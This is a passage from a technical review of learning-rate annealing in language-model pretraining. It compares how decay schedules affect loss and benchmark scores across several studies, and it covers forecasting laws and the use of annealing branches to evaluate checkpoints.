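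A gap of 2.45% matters because loss falls very slowly as developers add compute. In the fits of von Rütte and colleagues, loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.05 when the model and the data grow together, so lowering it by 2.45% normally takes about 1.6 times the compute. For ordinary language models, they list an exponent of −0.063, which they read off another group's plots. Applied to the gaps that Yano and colleagues measured, that exponent gives about 1.6 times the compute at 1 billion weights and 2.7 times at 8 billion. These conversions are rough, but they show how far off developers would be if they took the loss of a raw checkpoint as final.

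### The gap in benchmark scores

The same models differ much less, and less regularly, in their benchmark scores. Yano and colleagues tested them on seven benchmarks covering school science, everyday reasoning and questions about a short passage, with no worked examples in the prompt. The best decayed model averaged 1.7 points higher than the constant-rate model at 1 billion weights and 0.8 points higher at 8 billion.

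Even those figures overstate the effect, because they compare one constant-rate model with the best of six decayed ones. At the smaller size, the six decayed models averaged 58.5, against 58.0 for the constant-rate model. At the larger size they averaged 65.7, slightly below the constant-rate model's 66.3. The 8-billion model with the lowest loss scored 65.3, one point below a model whose loss was 0.127 nats higher.

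Some of this is noise. Two of the smaller models, both trained with a cosine schedule, ended with almost the same loss (2.376 and 2.379) but scored 50.7 and 66.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The team reports one run per schedule, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

We might also expect small gains on multiple-choice tests, which are usually scored by taking the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. If annealing raises the probability of the right answer from 40% to 45% on a question where it was already the most probable option, the loss falls but the score does not change.

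A gain of one or two points can still be large for pretraining. Yano and colleagues also trained their smaller models for six times as long, on 2 trillion tokens, which raised the constant-rate model's average from 58.0 to 60.7. At the end of the long run, the WSD models averaged 62.2, which was 1.5 points higher than the constant-rate model. The decay therefore added more than half as much as the extra 1.7 trillion tokens did. In the short run, WSD to zero had added only 0.5 points.

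Much of the improvement in loss does arrive late, at least when measured by the compute needed to reach the same loss without the decay phase. For multiple-choice scores, the controlled evidence supports only a modest gain and is too noisy to predict one for any particular model.

### New data and longer contexts in the same phase

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model mainly on Tamil. They kept the learning rate at 0.0003 for 43.5 billion tokens, then lowered it linearly to a tenth of that over the last 6.5 billion. At the start of the decay they also doubled the context length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. They dropped the broad web crawls, cut the number of datasets from 63 to 27, and added instruction-style text, which made up 23% of the new mixture.

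Training loss fell steeply at that point. Kumaresan and colleagues say the curve does not show how much each of the three changes contributed. They also warn that the validation losses of the two phases can't be compared because they were measured on different held-out texts.

The timing of the drop still helps separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the new text and longer context. Validation loss was 2.441 at the end of the stable phase, 2.080 after the first 1,000 steps of the decay and 1.903 at the end. After those 1,000 steps the learning rate was still at 93% of its peak. If the noise floor was around 0.1 nats, a 7% cut in the rate would have lowered the loss by less than 0.01. The loss actually fell by 0.361, two thirds of the whole apparent drop, so nearly all of that part must come from the new text and the longer context. The remaining 0.177 nats came while the rate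 fell from 93% to 10% of peak, but not all of this is due to the learning rate, because the model was still learning from the new mixture.

In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) reached a firmer conclusion from a similar loss curve. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 13 European languages and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10% of the run. In the same phase, they raised the share of high-quality text, such as news and books, to 30%. They attribute the sharp drop in loss to the better text, which is easier to predict.

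Aksenova and colleagues could be largely right that the change of text caused the late drop in loss, though they don't mention one reason why. They had already cut the learning rate to a fifth of its peak about 46,000 steps into a run of 715,000, because progress was slowing. If noise in the weights is proportional to the learning rate, as the simple theory holds, that cut removed four fifths of it and left only the last fifth for the final decay. But they describe no run that changed the text without decaying the learning rate, or decayed it without changing the text. The smaller models they trained to forecast the loss also combined the new mixture with a decay phase, so those runs don't separate the two effects either. Their explanation is therefore an assumption, and it is probably incomplete, because other teams saw sharp drops without any change of text.

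Measuring the loss on one fixed held-out text throughout the run would remove part of the ambiguity, because an easier test text could no longer lower the loss. The loss would still reflect what the model learns from the new training text. To separate that effect from the effect of the learning rate, a developer needs two runs that train on the same data and differ only in their learning rates.

### A control with the same data

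Yano and colleagues compared mid-training with and without learning-rate decay. They pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on OLMo 2's pretraining text mixture, then mid-trained them for 36,000 steps on OLMo 2's richer mid-training mixture. In the cleanest comparison, both models of a pair were pretrained at a constant learning rate. During mid-training, one model's rate stayed at its peak and the other's decayed linearly to zero. Both saw the same text with the same context length, so the learning rate accounts for any systematic difference between them.

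The decay lowered the loss by 0.062 nats for the model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.102 for the model with 8 billion. These reductions are close to the gaps in the runs without mid-training. The decay also raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger.

The table shows the change in each score from decay, in points. The first three columns of numbers compare WSD decayed to zero with a constant rate in ordinary pretraining, and the last two come from the mid-training experiment. A dash means the team did not run the benchmark at that stage.

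| Task type | Benchmark | 1B, 350B tokens | 1B, 2T tokens | 8B | 1B, mid-training | 8B, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning | HellaSwag | +1.3 | +2.7 | +3.8 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Everyday reasoning | WinoGrande | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Everyday reasoning | PIQA | +1.4 | +1.2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| School science | ARC-Easy | +1.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 | – | – |
| School science | ARC-Challenge | −2.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 | −2.0 | +4.8 |
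| School science | OpenBookQA | +0.2 | +1.8 | +1.4 | – | – |
| Reading a passage | BoolQ | +1.7 | −0.5 | −1.9 | – | – |
| Reading a passage | DROP | – | – | – | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | – | – | – | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| | **Average** | **+0.5** | **+1.5** | **+0.8** | **+0.1** | **+2.1** |

The gains on HellaSwag are the most convincing. The model has to pick the most likely ending to a short description of a scene, which is close to what pretraining teaches it. The benchmark also has about 10,000 questions, so chance typically shifts a score by well under a point. ARC-Challenge has only about 1,200, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Its changes range from −2.5 to +4.8, and most are too small to interpret individually.

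GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model answers after writing out its working, is the only mathematics benchmark in the table. Decay added about a point at each size, less than the standard error of the test, so this experiment gives no evidence that mathematics gains more than other subjects.

A longer version of the experiment gave the opposite result. After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 500 billion of mid-training, the smaller model scored 23.1 on GSM8K at a constant rate and 13.7 with a decay, although the decay had lowered its loss by 0.055 nats. This result is doubtful because the decayed model's scores on four of the five benchmarks match, to the decimal, those of another model in the comparison that had a different pretraining schedule. Two separately trained models would rarely agree so closely, so the scores were probably copied by mistake.

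In the experiment, the learning rate used on the new text had a much larger effect on mathematics. Other models had finished pretraining with a decay to 10% of the peak rate and began mid-training at that rate. At 8 billion weights, a WSD model that stayed at 10% throughout mid-training scored 42.4 on GSM8K, while the model trained on the same text at the full rate scored 52.8. Decaying the rate further, from 10% to zero, gave a GSM8K score of 39.7 and a loss 0.024 nats higher than staying at 10%.

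The two-term formula from the previous section fits these results. At 10% of the peak learning rate, little noise remains, but the model still has a lot to learn from the new text, and a lower rate slows that learning. In this experiment, the learning rate used on the mathematical text changed the GSM8K score by ten points, while the final decay changed it by one. So when a model's mathematics scores jump in a late phase that also introduces new data, the data are the more likely cause.

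### The sharp rises in LLM-jp-4

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that scores themselves can rise steeply during a decay. They held the text mixture and context length fixed within each of their two pretraining phases, so a change in the data could not have caused the jump in scores at the start of a decay.

In the first phase, the team made copies of the run and lowered the learning rate only on the copies, ending the decays after about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores on the team's Japanese and English test suites rose rapidly each time. In the second phase, scores climbed gradually until the decay began, after about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply. That decay lasted 50,000 steps, or about 420 billion tokens, 4% of all pretraining. Judging by the slow climb before it, a constant learning rate would have added little over such a short stretch, so most of the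 rise should belong to the annealing gap.

The rise was most pronounced on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when the model wrote out its reasoning step by step (chain of thought). This is plausibly because a written solution succeeds only if nearly every step is right, so small improvements multiply. If a solution takes 100 tokens and any wrong token spoils it, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time solves 37% of the problems, while one that gets each right 99.2% of the time solves 45%. Real solutions are more forgiving, but the example shows how a change too small to affect most multiple-choice answers could move a score that depends on a long answer.

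Three things weaken this evidence. Liu and colleagues plot the rises as curves but give no table of scores before and after the decay, so the size of the gain can only be estimated from a plot. They used these scores only to follow progress and caution that the scores are not a final assessment. Their pretraining corpus also contained about 3 million tokens of GSM8K itself, sampled at the highest weight they used. That amount fits the practice problems published with the benchmark, not its much smaller test set, but it would have taught the model the format and style of the questions, so the rise on GSM8K may be larger than it would be on unfamiliar mathematics.

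Yano and colleagues found a one-point gain on the same benchmark, and the timing of the decay may explain why the results differ. Their mid-training decay started as soon as the mathematical text arrived, so it removed the model's noise but left less opportunity to learn from the new text, and the two effects may have nearly cancelled. The LLM-jp-4 models trained at the full rate on their second mixture, which had more mathematics and code, for about 3.8 trillion tokens before the decay began. By then they had presumably learned much of what they could from the mixture and were limited more by noise.

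If that is right, the late rise should be largest for models that have trained for a long time at a high learning rate on the relevant material and are then tested on long written answers. A large WSD run near the end of its stable phase fits this description. But the evidence comes from the curves of one project, and nobody seems to have tested the idea with a matched pair of runs.

### Model size and run length

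The pairs of models that Yano and colleagues trained allow a rough comparison across sizes and budgets. All used the same peak learning rate, but differences in batch size complicate the comparison. The table uses the WSD model whose learning rate decayed to zero. For mid-training, it uses the model that was pretrained at a constant learning rate, which then decayed to zero during mid-training.

| Run | Tokens per step | Gap in loss (nats) | Gap as share of loss |
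|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350B tokens | 4.2 million | 0.071 | 2.9% |
| 1B, 350B tokens plus mid-training | 4.2 million | 0.062 | 2.7% |
| 1B, 2T tokens | 16.8 million | 0.048 | 1.8% |
| 1B, 2T tokens plus mid-training | 16.8 million | 0.055 | 2.4% |
| 8B | 12.6 million | 0.114 | 5.4% |
| 8B plus mid-training | 12.6 million | 0.102 | 5.1% |

The gap is larger for the larger models, even though their batches were three times the size of those in the smaller models' shorter runs. Tripling the batch size should divide the noise floor by about 1.7, so at equal batch sizes the gap at 8 billion weights might have been nearly three times the gap at 1 billion.

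That does not fit with the constant 2.45% in diffusion models. The learning rate may explain the difference. von Rütte and colleagues used a method that adjusts the rate to the model's width and depth, while Yano and colleagues gave both sizes the same peak rate of 0.0003. If that rate was higher than ideal for the larger model, its weights would have fluctuated more, leaving more noise for the decay to remove. This can't be checked with only two sizes and one learning rate.

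The effect of run length is harder to isolate. The gap in the 2-trillion-token run was a third smaller than in the short run, but its batches were four times as large, which by the same reasoning should have halved the gap. If so, the extra length slightly widened it. The comparison is also weak because the validation losses probably come from different held-out texts. The constant-rate model ended the long run with a loss of 2.625, higher than the 2.431 it reached after a sixth of the training, and more training on the same kind of text should have lowered the loss.

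Before the main training, Liu and colleagues tested the schedule on a smaller stand-in model for up to 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens. Results kept improving as they lengthened the decay, over the whole range they tried. The measured gain from the decay therefore depends on its length as well as on the model, and a short decay may understate it.

The models with direct comparisons have at most 8 billion weights. The extrapolated check on diffusion models goes up to 10 billion, and the larger of the two LLM-jp-4 models has 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token. Commercial frontier models are much larger. Bigger batches should shrink the gap, more weights at an unchanged learning rate seem to widen it, and careful retuning of the rate may keep it about the same. A developer could reasonably start by estimating the gap at 2% to 6% of the loss, but the published evidence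 doesn't guarantee that a frontier run will fall within that range.

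## Reading a raw checkpoint and forecasting the end of the run

An annealing gap of 2% to 6% can be larger than all the improvement a run would still make at the high learning rate. A developer who reads the loss curve without correcting for this gap can therefore be wrong about how good the model is now, what loss the run will end at, and which of two runs is ahead.

### The misreadings in numbers

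Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted an equation that gives the loss at step $s$ from the learning rates up to that step:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$S_1$ is the summed learning rate, which measures progress as it does in the two-term formula. $S_2$ measures how far the rate has come down, with a delay. Each cut in the rate feeds into $S_2$ over roughly the next thousand steps and eventually adds a thousand times its own size. For a model with 594 million weights, batches of 4 million tokens and a peak rate of 0.0002, they found

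$$L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$$

Decaying the learning rate completely, from 0.0002 to zero, brings $S_2$ close to 0.2, so annealing can lower this model's loss by at most 0.082 nats. The table applies the equation to four kinds of model at four training lengths. In the WSD runs, the learning rate decays linearly over the last 20% of training, and in both kinds of cosine run it decays to zero.

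| Steps (tokens) | Constant rate, as in a WSD stable phase | Checkpoint from a 60,000-step cosine run | Cosine run planned to end here | WSD run planned to end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (60B) | 2.862 | 2.859 | 2.891 | 2.820 |
| 30,000 (120B) | 2.788 | 2.768 | 2.781 | 2.729 |
| 45,000 (180B) | 2.756 | 2.722 | 2.734 | 2.691 |
| 60,000 (240B) | 2.737 | 2.706 | 2.706 | 2.669 |

During the stable phase of a WSD run, a checkpoint's raw loss is always higher than the loss the model would have reached if the last fifth of its steps had been a decay. At 30,000 steps, the raw loss is 2.788 and the annealed loss would have been 2.729. The gap grows from 0.042 nats at 15,000 steps to 0.069 at 60,000 because a longer run has a longer decay, which gives the weights more time to settle. By this equation, a raw checkpoint at 60,000 steps has the same loss as an annealed model trained for about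 28,000.

A line fitted to the stable phase carries the error forward to the end of the run. Suppose the decay begins at step 48,000, when the loss is 2.752. Extending the constant-rate curve to step 60,000 predicts a loss of 2.737, an improvement of 0.014. The actual final loss is 2.669, an improvement about six times as large.

A line fitted inside the decay phase errs the other way, predicting too low a loss if the developer then extends the run. The loss falls by 0.043 in the second half of the decay, and at that pace another 12,000 steps would bring it down to 2.583. But developers normally extend a WSD run from the checkpoint saved before the decay. The equation gives 2.656 for a 72,000-step run extended this way, only 0.012 better than the 60,000-step run.

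Cosine checkpoints are harder to interpret. After 45,000 steps of a 60,000-step cosine run, the rate is still 15% of its peak, so some noise remains. But the summed learning rate is 5.85, against 4.5 for a cosine run planned to end at 45,000 steps, so the longer run has made more progress. In this fit the extra progress outweighs the noise, and the longer run's checkpoint has a loss 0.012 nats lower. Hu and colleagues measured the opposite on their much smaller model, where the run planned to end at a given step always had the lowest loss at that step. Which loss is lower probably depends on how noisy the gradients are, and Tissue and colleagues used large batches and a fairly low peak rate. Either way, the loss of a checkpoint from a long cosine run can't be substituted for the final loss of a shorter one, or vice versa.

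The ranking of two schedules can also reverse during a run. At 45,000 steps, a cosine run is 0.034 nats ahead of a WSD run in its stable phase, yet at 60,000 steps the WSD run finishes 0.037 nats ahead. The final margin would probably be smaller with better-tuned peak rates, since the six decayed models of each size that Yano and colleagues trained finished within 0.02 nats of each other. But even if the two runs finished level, the cosine run's lead at 45,000 steps would be misleading.

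Rankings can change for reasons that have little to do with annealing. *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) compared AdamW with a new optimizer on a model with 162 million weights, using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. AdamW was 21.5 points ahead after 0.26 billion tokens, but the new optimizer had overtaken it by about 1.1 billion and finished 0.61 points ahead at 3.2 billion. Even a perfect correction for the learning rate would not have predicted this reversal from the first checkpoint.

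A developer may also compare a mid-run loss with a forecast from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with model size and data. The best-known form, from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, is fitted only to the final losses of completed runs. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, point out that such a law is biased at intermediate steps, because the learning rate has not yet fallen as far as it had by the end of the runs used for the fit. A healthy run in its stable phase will therefore look behind schedule.

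### What the gap is worth in compute

If loss falls as compute to the power $-b$, then lowering the loss by a fraction $g$ takes

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\right)^{1/b}$$

times the compute. The exponent is small, so the result is very sensitive to it. The table shows illustrative values.

| Gap | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.05$ | $b = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 2.45% | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.3× |
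| 6% | 1.9× | 3.4× | 7.9× |

The middle column is closest to the exponents that von Rütte and colleagues fitted for diffusion models, which range from 0.0496 to 0.0522 depending on how the training process corrupts the text.

These are exponents for a pure power law, which would reach zero loss with enough compute. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. With an irreducible loss $L_0$, the formula becomes $L = L_0 + A\,C^{-a}$, where $C$ is now compute, and a drop of $\Delta$ nats takes

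$$\left(\frac{L-L_0}{L-L_0-\Delta}\right)^{1/a}$$

times the compute. The pure power law is then only a local approximation, with $b = a(L-L_0)/L$. As the loss approaches $L_0$, that slope shrinks and the same gap becomes worth more compute.

The correction can be large, as in the fitted equation from Tissue and colleagues. At 60,000 steps and a constant rate, the loss is 2.737 and the constant term is 2.628, so longer training at that rate can remove at most 0.109 nats. The annealing gap is 0.069 nats, or 63% of that maximum. With $a = 0.55$, a run that never decayed would need six times as many steps to reach the annealed loss. A pure power law with the local slope, $b = 0.022$, would predict only 3.2 times as many.

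Part of this constant is the noise floor rather than the unpredictability of text. In a simplified model that Luo and colleagues analyse, the constant is proportional to the starting learning rate, so a constant-rate run cannot get below it. A gap larger than $L - L_0$ would have no compute equivalent on this measure.

The result of the conversion therefore depends on the question being asked. Matching the annealed model by training the same model longer at the same learning rate takes six times as much training. The exponents near 0.05 apply when model size and data grow together, and they give a factor of about 1.6. To judge a model during training, it is more useful to find the annealed model that has the same loss as the raw checkpoint. In the worked example, the checkpoint at 60,000 steps matched an annealed model trained for 28,000 steps, so the raw loss understated progress by a factor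 of about 2.1. The same ambiguity affects evaluation intervals set in compute.

### Correcting with a constant offset

The easiest correction is to multiply every raw loss by a fixed factor taken from earlier runs. For their whole scaling study, von Rütte and colleagues trained 510 models without learning-rate decay so that they could read the loss for every training length from a single curve. They argue that a developer can apply the 2.45% correction afterwards.

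In the worked example, the offset corrects 2.737 to 2.670 at 60,000 steps, within 0.001 nats of the calculated 2.669. At 15,000 steps it gives 2.792, but the decayed run gives 2.820, so the correction is 0.028 nats too large. The shorter run decays over only 3,000 steps, which gives its weights less time to settle.

Model size is a more serious problem. Tissue and colleagues compared constant-rate runs with WSD runs that decayed over the last 10%, and found that the drop in loss grew with model size and run length. To fit several sizes at once, they multiplied the annealing term by $N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $\gamma$ is positive. Von Rütte and colleagues found no such growth, perhaps because they tuned the learning rate more carefully.

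The offset is therefore only safe between runs whose learning rates were tuned in the same way. Yano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model at a constant rate to a loss of 2.119. Applying a 2.45% offset gives 2.067, but their WSD model reached 2.005. The remaining error of 0.062 nats corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute at $b = 0.05$. An offset also double-counts part of the gain on a cosine checkpoint, whose loss already includes it, and leaves out any effect of changing the training text during the decay.

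An error that grows with model size can also distort the choice of model. Developers use scaling studies to decide how to split a fixed compute budget between more weights and more tokens. If annealing helps larger models more, raw losses make the larger models look worse than they will be, and the study recommends a model that is too small. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the model size and suppose that, at fixed compute, the raw loss near its minimum is $L^* + k(x-x^*)^2$. If the annealing gap grows by $c$ for each unit of $x$, the minimum after annealing moves to

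$$x^* + \frac{c}{2k}$$

The gaps that Yano and colleagues measured at 1 billion and 8 billion weights give $c \approx 0.02$. If choosing a model four times too large or too small raises the loss by 0.03 nats, then $k \approx 0.016$, and the best model is nearly twice as large as the one with the lowest raw loss. The 0.03 is an assumption, but curves like these are usually shallow near the minimum, so a small difference in the gap can move the minimum a long way.

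The alternative is to anneal every checkpoint before comparing them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this for the compute sweeps in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The sweeps covered four families: ordinary language models and a diffusion variant, each with and without a component that routes predictions through human-readable concepts. Annealing every checkpoint takes much more work than applying an offset, but it doesn't assume that the gap between raw and annealed checkpoints is the same for every size and family.

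### Predicting the loss from the schedule

The equation from Tissue and colleagues predicts loss from the whole learning-rate schedule instead of using a single offset. They fitted four constants to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules not used in the fit. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 nats, less than a tenth of the annealing gap in the worked example. They also report good results on a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

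A fifth number, the decay factor $\lambda$, sets how long a cut in the rate keeps lowering the loss. Tissue and colleagues chose it by hand. At 0.999 the effect lasts about 1,000 steps, and the equation favours a square-root decay and a longer decay phase. At 0.99 it lasts about 100 steps, and the equation favours a decay shaped like $1-x^2$, which Dremov and colleagues found leaves a lot of noise. Tissue and colleagues tested whether AdamW's memory of past gradients explained the delay, found that it did not, and left the cause open.

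In the noise-floor model, the weights settle faster in steep directions than in flat ones, which suggests a cause. Using a single $\lambda$ assumes that they settle at the same speed in all directions. If they don't, the loss should fall quickly after a learning-rate cut and then keep falling slowly.

Luo and colleagues trained a model at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, cut the rate to 0.00009 in a single step and continued training. They compared its loss with that of a constant-rate run at equal summed learning rate to isolate the effect of the cut. A single $\lambda$ implies an exponential curve, which reached 99% of its final value within about 460 steps, but the measured difference in loss was still growing after thousands of steps, and a power law fitted it better.

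They combined this with the progress term into what they call the multi-power law:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k\right)^{-\beta}\right]$$

$S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates over the warmup, $S_1$ is the sum since then, and $S_k$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the rate, $\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k$, lowers the loss by an amount that starts at zero and approaches $B$ times the cut, and the formula adds up these reductions. A developer has to fit seven constants: $L_0$, $A$, $B$, $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

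For the main test, Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, one with a constant rate, one with a cosine schedule and one with a single abrupt cut, then predicted WSD runs and 72,000-step runs that were not in the fit. The average error in loss was 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 for models with 25, 100 and 400 million weights, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for the equation from Tissue and colleagues. Repeating a run with different random seeds changed the loss by about 0.001, so neither law is far from the best possible accuracy. Luo and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and their test set included abrupt cuts in the rate, where an exponential like the Tissue equation should do worst.

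Another test compared two ways to forecast the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run. A Chinchilla-style law needed six completed cosine runs, while the multi-power law used the full loss curves of two 24,000-step runs. The multi-power law's error was less than a third as large, and its runs used about a fifth of the compute.

Laws like these can still mislead a developer who uses them to choose a schedule, because a search for the lowest predicted loss also finds schedules where the prediction is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that such a search with the law of Tissue and colleagues ends in a degenerate schedule, so a law with a small average error can still have a bad optimum. When they ran the search with their own law, it produced a schedule with a long constant phase and a decay close to $(1-x)^{1.5}$, although they had fit the law without any WSD runs. In real training, this schedule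 beat cosine by more than 0.02 nats and also beat WSD schedules with tuned decay lengths.

The law for kernel regression by Li and colleagues comes from theory, and it explains why the multi-power form works. Its noise term adds up past learning rates, each weighted by how much of its noise survives. Integrating by parts turns that sum over rates into a sum over cuts in the rate:

$$\int_0^t K(t-z)\,\gamma(z)\,dz = \gamma(0)\,F(t) - \int_0^t F(t-z)\,\bigl[-\gamma'(z)\bigr]\,dz, \qquad F(u) \propto 1-(1+u)^{-(1-1/\beta)}$$

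The first term on the right settles to a constant, the noise floor at the starting rate. The second has the same shape as the sum in the multi-power law, where each cut in the learning rate is multiplied by a saturating power law. Here $\beta$ is the curvature exponent from the regression model, not the $\beta$ that Luo and colleagues fit. The match is incomplete because their law also includes a factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$ that the quadratic theory doesn't produce. They suspect that changing the learning rate changes the curvature itself.

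| Law | Inputs | Effect of a cut in the rate | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and colleagues | Learning rate at each step; four fitted constants and a hand-set $\lambda$ | Builds up exponentially over a fixed number of steps | Mean error about 0.2% on unseen 60,000-step runs |
| Luo and colleagues | Learning rate at each step; seven fitted constants | Builds up as a power law in the summed learning rate | Average error 0.004 to 0.005 nats, 25 to 400 million weights |
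| Li and colleagues | Learning rate and batch size over time; exponents for task difficulty and curvature | Builds up as a power law in the summed learning rate | Exact only up to constant factors in the theory; also fitted to models of 0.1 to 1 billion weights |

All these laws assume that the conditions they were fitted under still hold. Tissue and colleagues require the same data, peak rate, batch size and warmup, so their law does not cover a run that switches to a richer text mixture during its decay, which is the period a developer wants to forecast. Luo and colleagues found that their law fits slightly worse at higher peak rates, explaining 99.75% of the variation in loss at a peak rate of 0.0003 and 99.4% at 0.0006. They also saw small deviations on very long runs. They attribute these problems to simplifications in the law, such as treating the effect of a learning-rate cut as independent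 of the rates that came before it.

The loss curve of a WSD run contains no information about annealing until the decay starts, which is the biggest obstacle to forecasting the end of the run. At a constant rate $S_2$ is zero, so any value of $C$ fits the stable phase equally well. Tissue and colleagues say that their equation can be fitted to any schedule except a constant one. The annealing constants have to come from elsewhere, such as smaller models with the same set-up or a short decay on a copy of the run. Tissue and colleagues used smaller models in their size extension to predict the curve of a 1.2-billion-weight model. The loss curve of a cosine run does contain information about annealing throughout the decay, but progress and annealing change together, so a fit to the first half of one run may not separate them well.

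Extrapolating across sizes is also much less accurate than extrapolating across schedules. Madsen and colleagues predicted the loss of their 8-billion-weight model from small-scale fits to within 0.11 nats. That error is respectable for a forecast over such a range, but it is about as large as the whole annealing gap Yano and colleagues measured at the same size.

### From a forecast of loss to a forecast of a score

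An exact forecast of the final loss would still leave the benchmark scores uncertain, because loss averages over every token in the held-out text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with any particular test. Luo and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of a model trained with their optimized schedule to those of a cosine-trained model that had a higher loss.

| Benchmark | Task | Cosine | Optimized schedule | Change |
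|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 46.54 | 48.71 | +2.17 |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 48.44 | 50.30 | +1.86 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 52.71 | 53.79 | +1.08 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending | 37.12 | 37.74 | +0.62 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 43.56 | 44.09 | +0.53 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 65.13 | 65.07 | −0.06 |

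The same improvement in loss moved one score by two points and did not change another. Some of the smaller changes mean little, such as RTE's gain of 1.08 points, which is three more correct answers on a validation set of 277 questions. LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, so its gain is less likely to be due to chance.

A steeper relationship is possible, and it would make mid-run forecasts much worse. Suppose that accuracy on some task rises along an S-shaped curve as the loss falls:

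$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(L-2.70)/0.03}}$$

The model then goes from 5% to 95% correct while its loss falls by about 0.18 nats. In the worked example, the raw checkpoint at 60,000 steps, with a loss of 2.737, would score 23%, and the annealed model, with a loss of 2.669, would score 74%. If the middle of the curve were at a loss of 2.50 instead of 2.70, both models would score below 1%, and if it were at 2.90, both would score above 99%. A tester who saw under 1% or over 99% on the raw checkpoint would be right to expect little change from annealing. A tester who saw 23% would also need to know how steep the curve is to tell whether the model was about to solve the task.

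The curve is invented, and none of the six benchmarks above changed nearly as much. The closest published case is the sharp rise in GSM8K scores that Liu and colleagues saw as they decayed the learning rate, but their plots do not show the slope of accuracy against loss.

A steep curve also magnifies errors in the loss forecast. At the middle of this curve, an error of 0.005 nats, typical of the schedule-based laws, shifts the predicted score by about four points. An error of 0.11 nats would span scores from 14% to 86%. To forecast such a score, a developer needs a curve of accuracy against loss from earlier models of the same family. Those models should be annealed, because raw and annealed models did not lie on the same curve in the 8-billion-weight comparison by Yano and colleagues.

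## Measuring a checkpoint with an annealing branch

A developer can measure how much annealing lowers a run's loss, and how the annealed model scores on benchmarks, by running an annealing branch. This is a copy of the run whose learning rate comes down while the original continues at the high rate. The branch takes extra compute, but the loss curve of a run in its stable phase contains no information about how much annealing will lower the loss, and the forecasting laws predict loss, not benchmark scores.

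### The procedure

The developer first saves the full training state at some point in the stable phase. To continue smoothly, the copy needs the weights, the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight, and its position in the training data. For a model with 8.6 billion weights, the weights and averages take up about 100 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

Next, the developer starts a second training job from a copy of that state and lowers its learning rate to zero, or to a small floor, over a set number of steps. The copy and the original should train on the same text, so that the learning rate is the only difference between them. When the decay ends, the developer tests the copy. The original run continues throughout, and nothing from the branch goes back into it.

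The result of a branch applies to the token count at which the branch ends. A branch that starts at step 900,000 and decays over 100,000 steps gives the model that a WSD run planned for a million steps would have produced. To measure the annealing gap, the developer should therefore compare the branch's final model with the main run's raw checkpoint at step 1,000,000. Comparing it with the raw checkpoint at step 900,000 would overstate the gap, because that checkpoint has had less training.

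Both models need testing on text that neither has trained on. Dremov and colleagues tested models on old training batches and found that a model at the end of its constant-rate phase did markedly better on the batches it had seen most recently. Models that had been through a decay showed a different pattern, so comparing the two on recent training text would be misleading.

### The branches of LLM-jp-4

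Liu and colleagues used this procedure on the 8-billion-parameter model in the LLM-jp-4 project. Its first pretraining phase lasted 3,000,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Each decay lowered the learning rate to zero along the square-root shape over 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens.

| Decay starts at step | Decay ends at step | Tokens at the end | Decay length as share of the steps before it |
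|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.1 trillion | 11% |
| 1,900,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.2 trillion | 5.3% |
| 2,900,000 | 3,000,000 | 6.3 trillion | 3.4% |

The third branch became the final model of the phase, so the run needed that decay anyway. The other two branches took 200,000 extra steps, 6.7% of the phase, and produced finished models at one third and two thirds of the phase. Their scores rose rapidly once the decay began. The team considers the three models comparable across token counts because they share the same warmup and stable phase.

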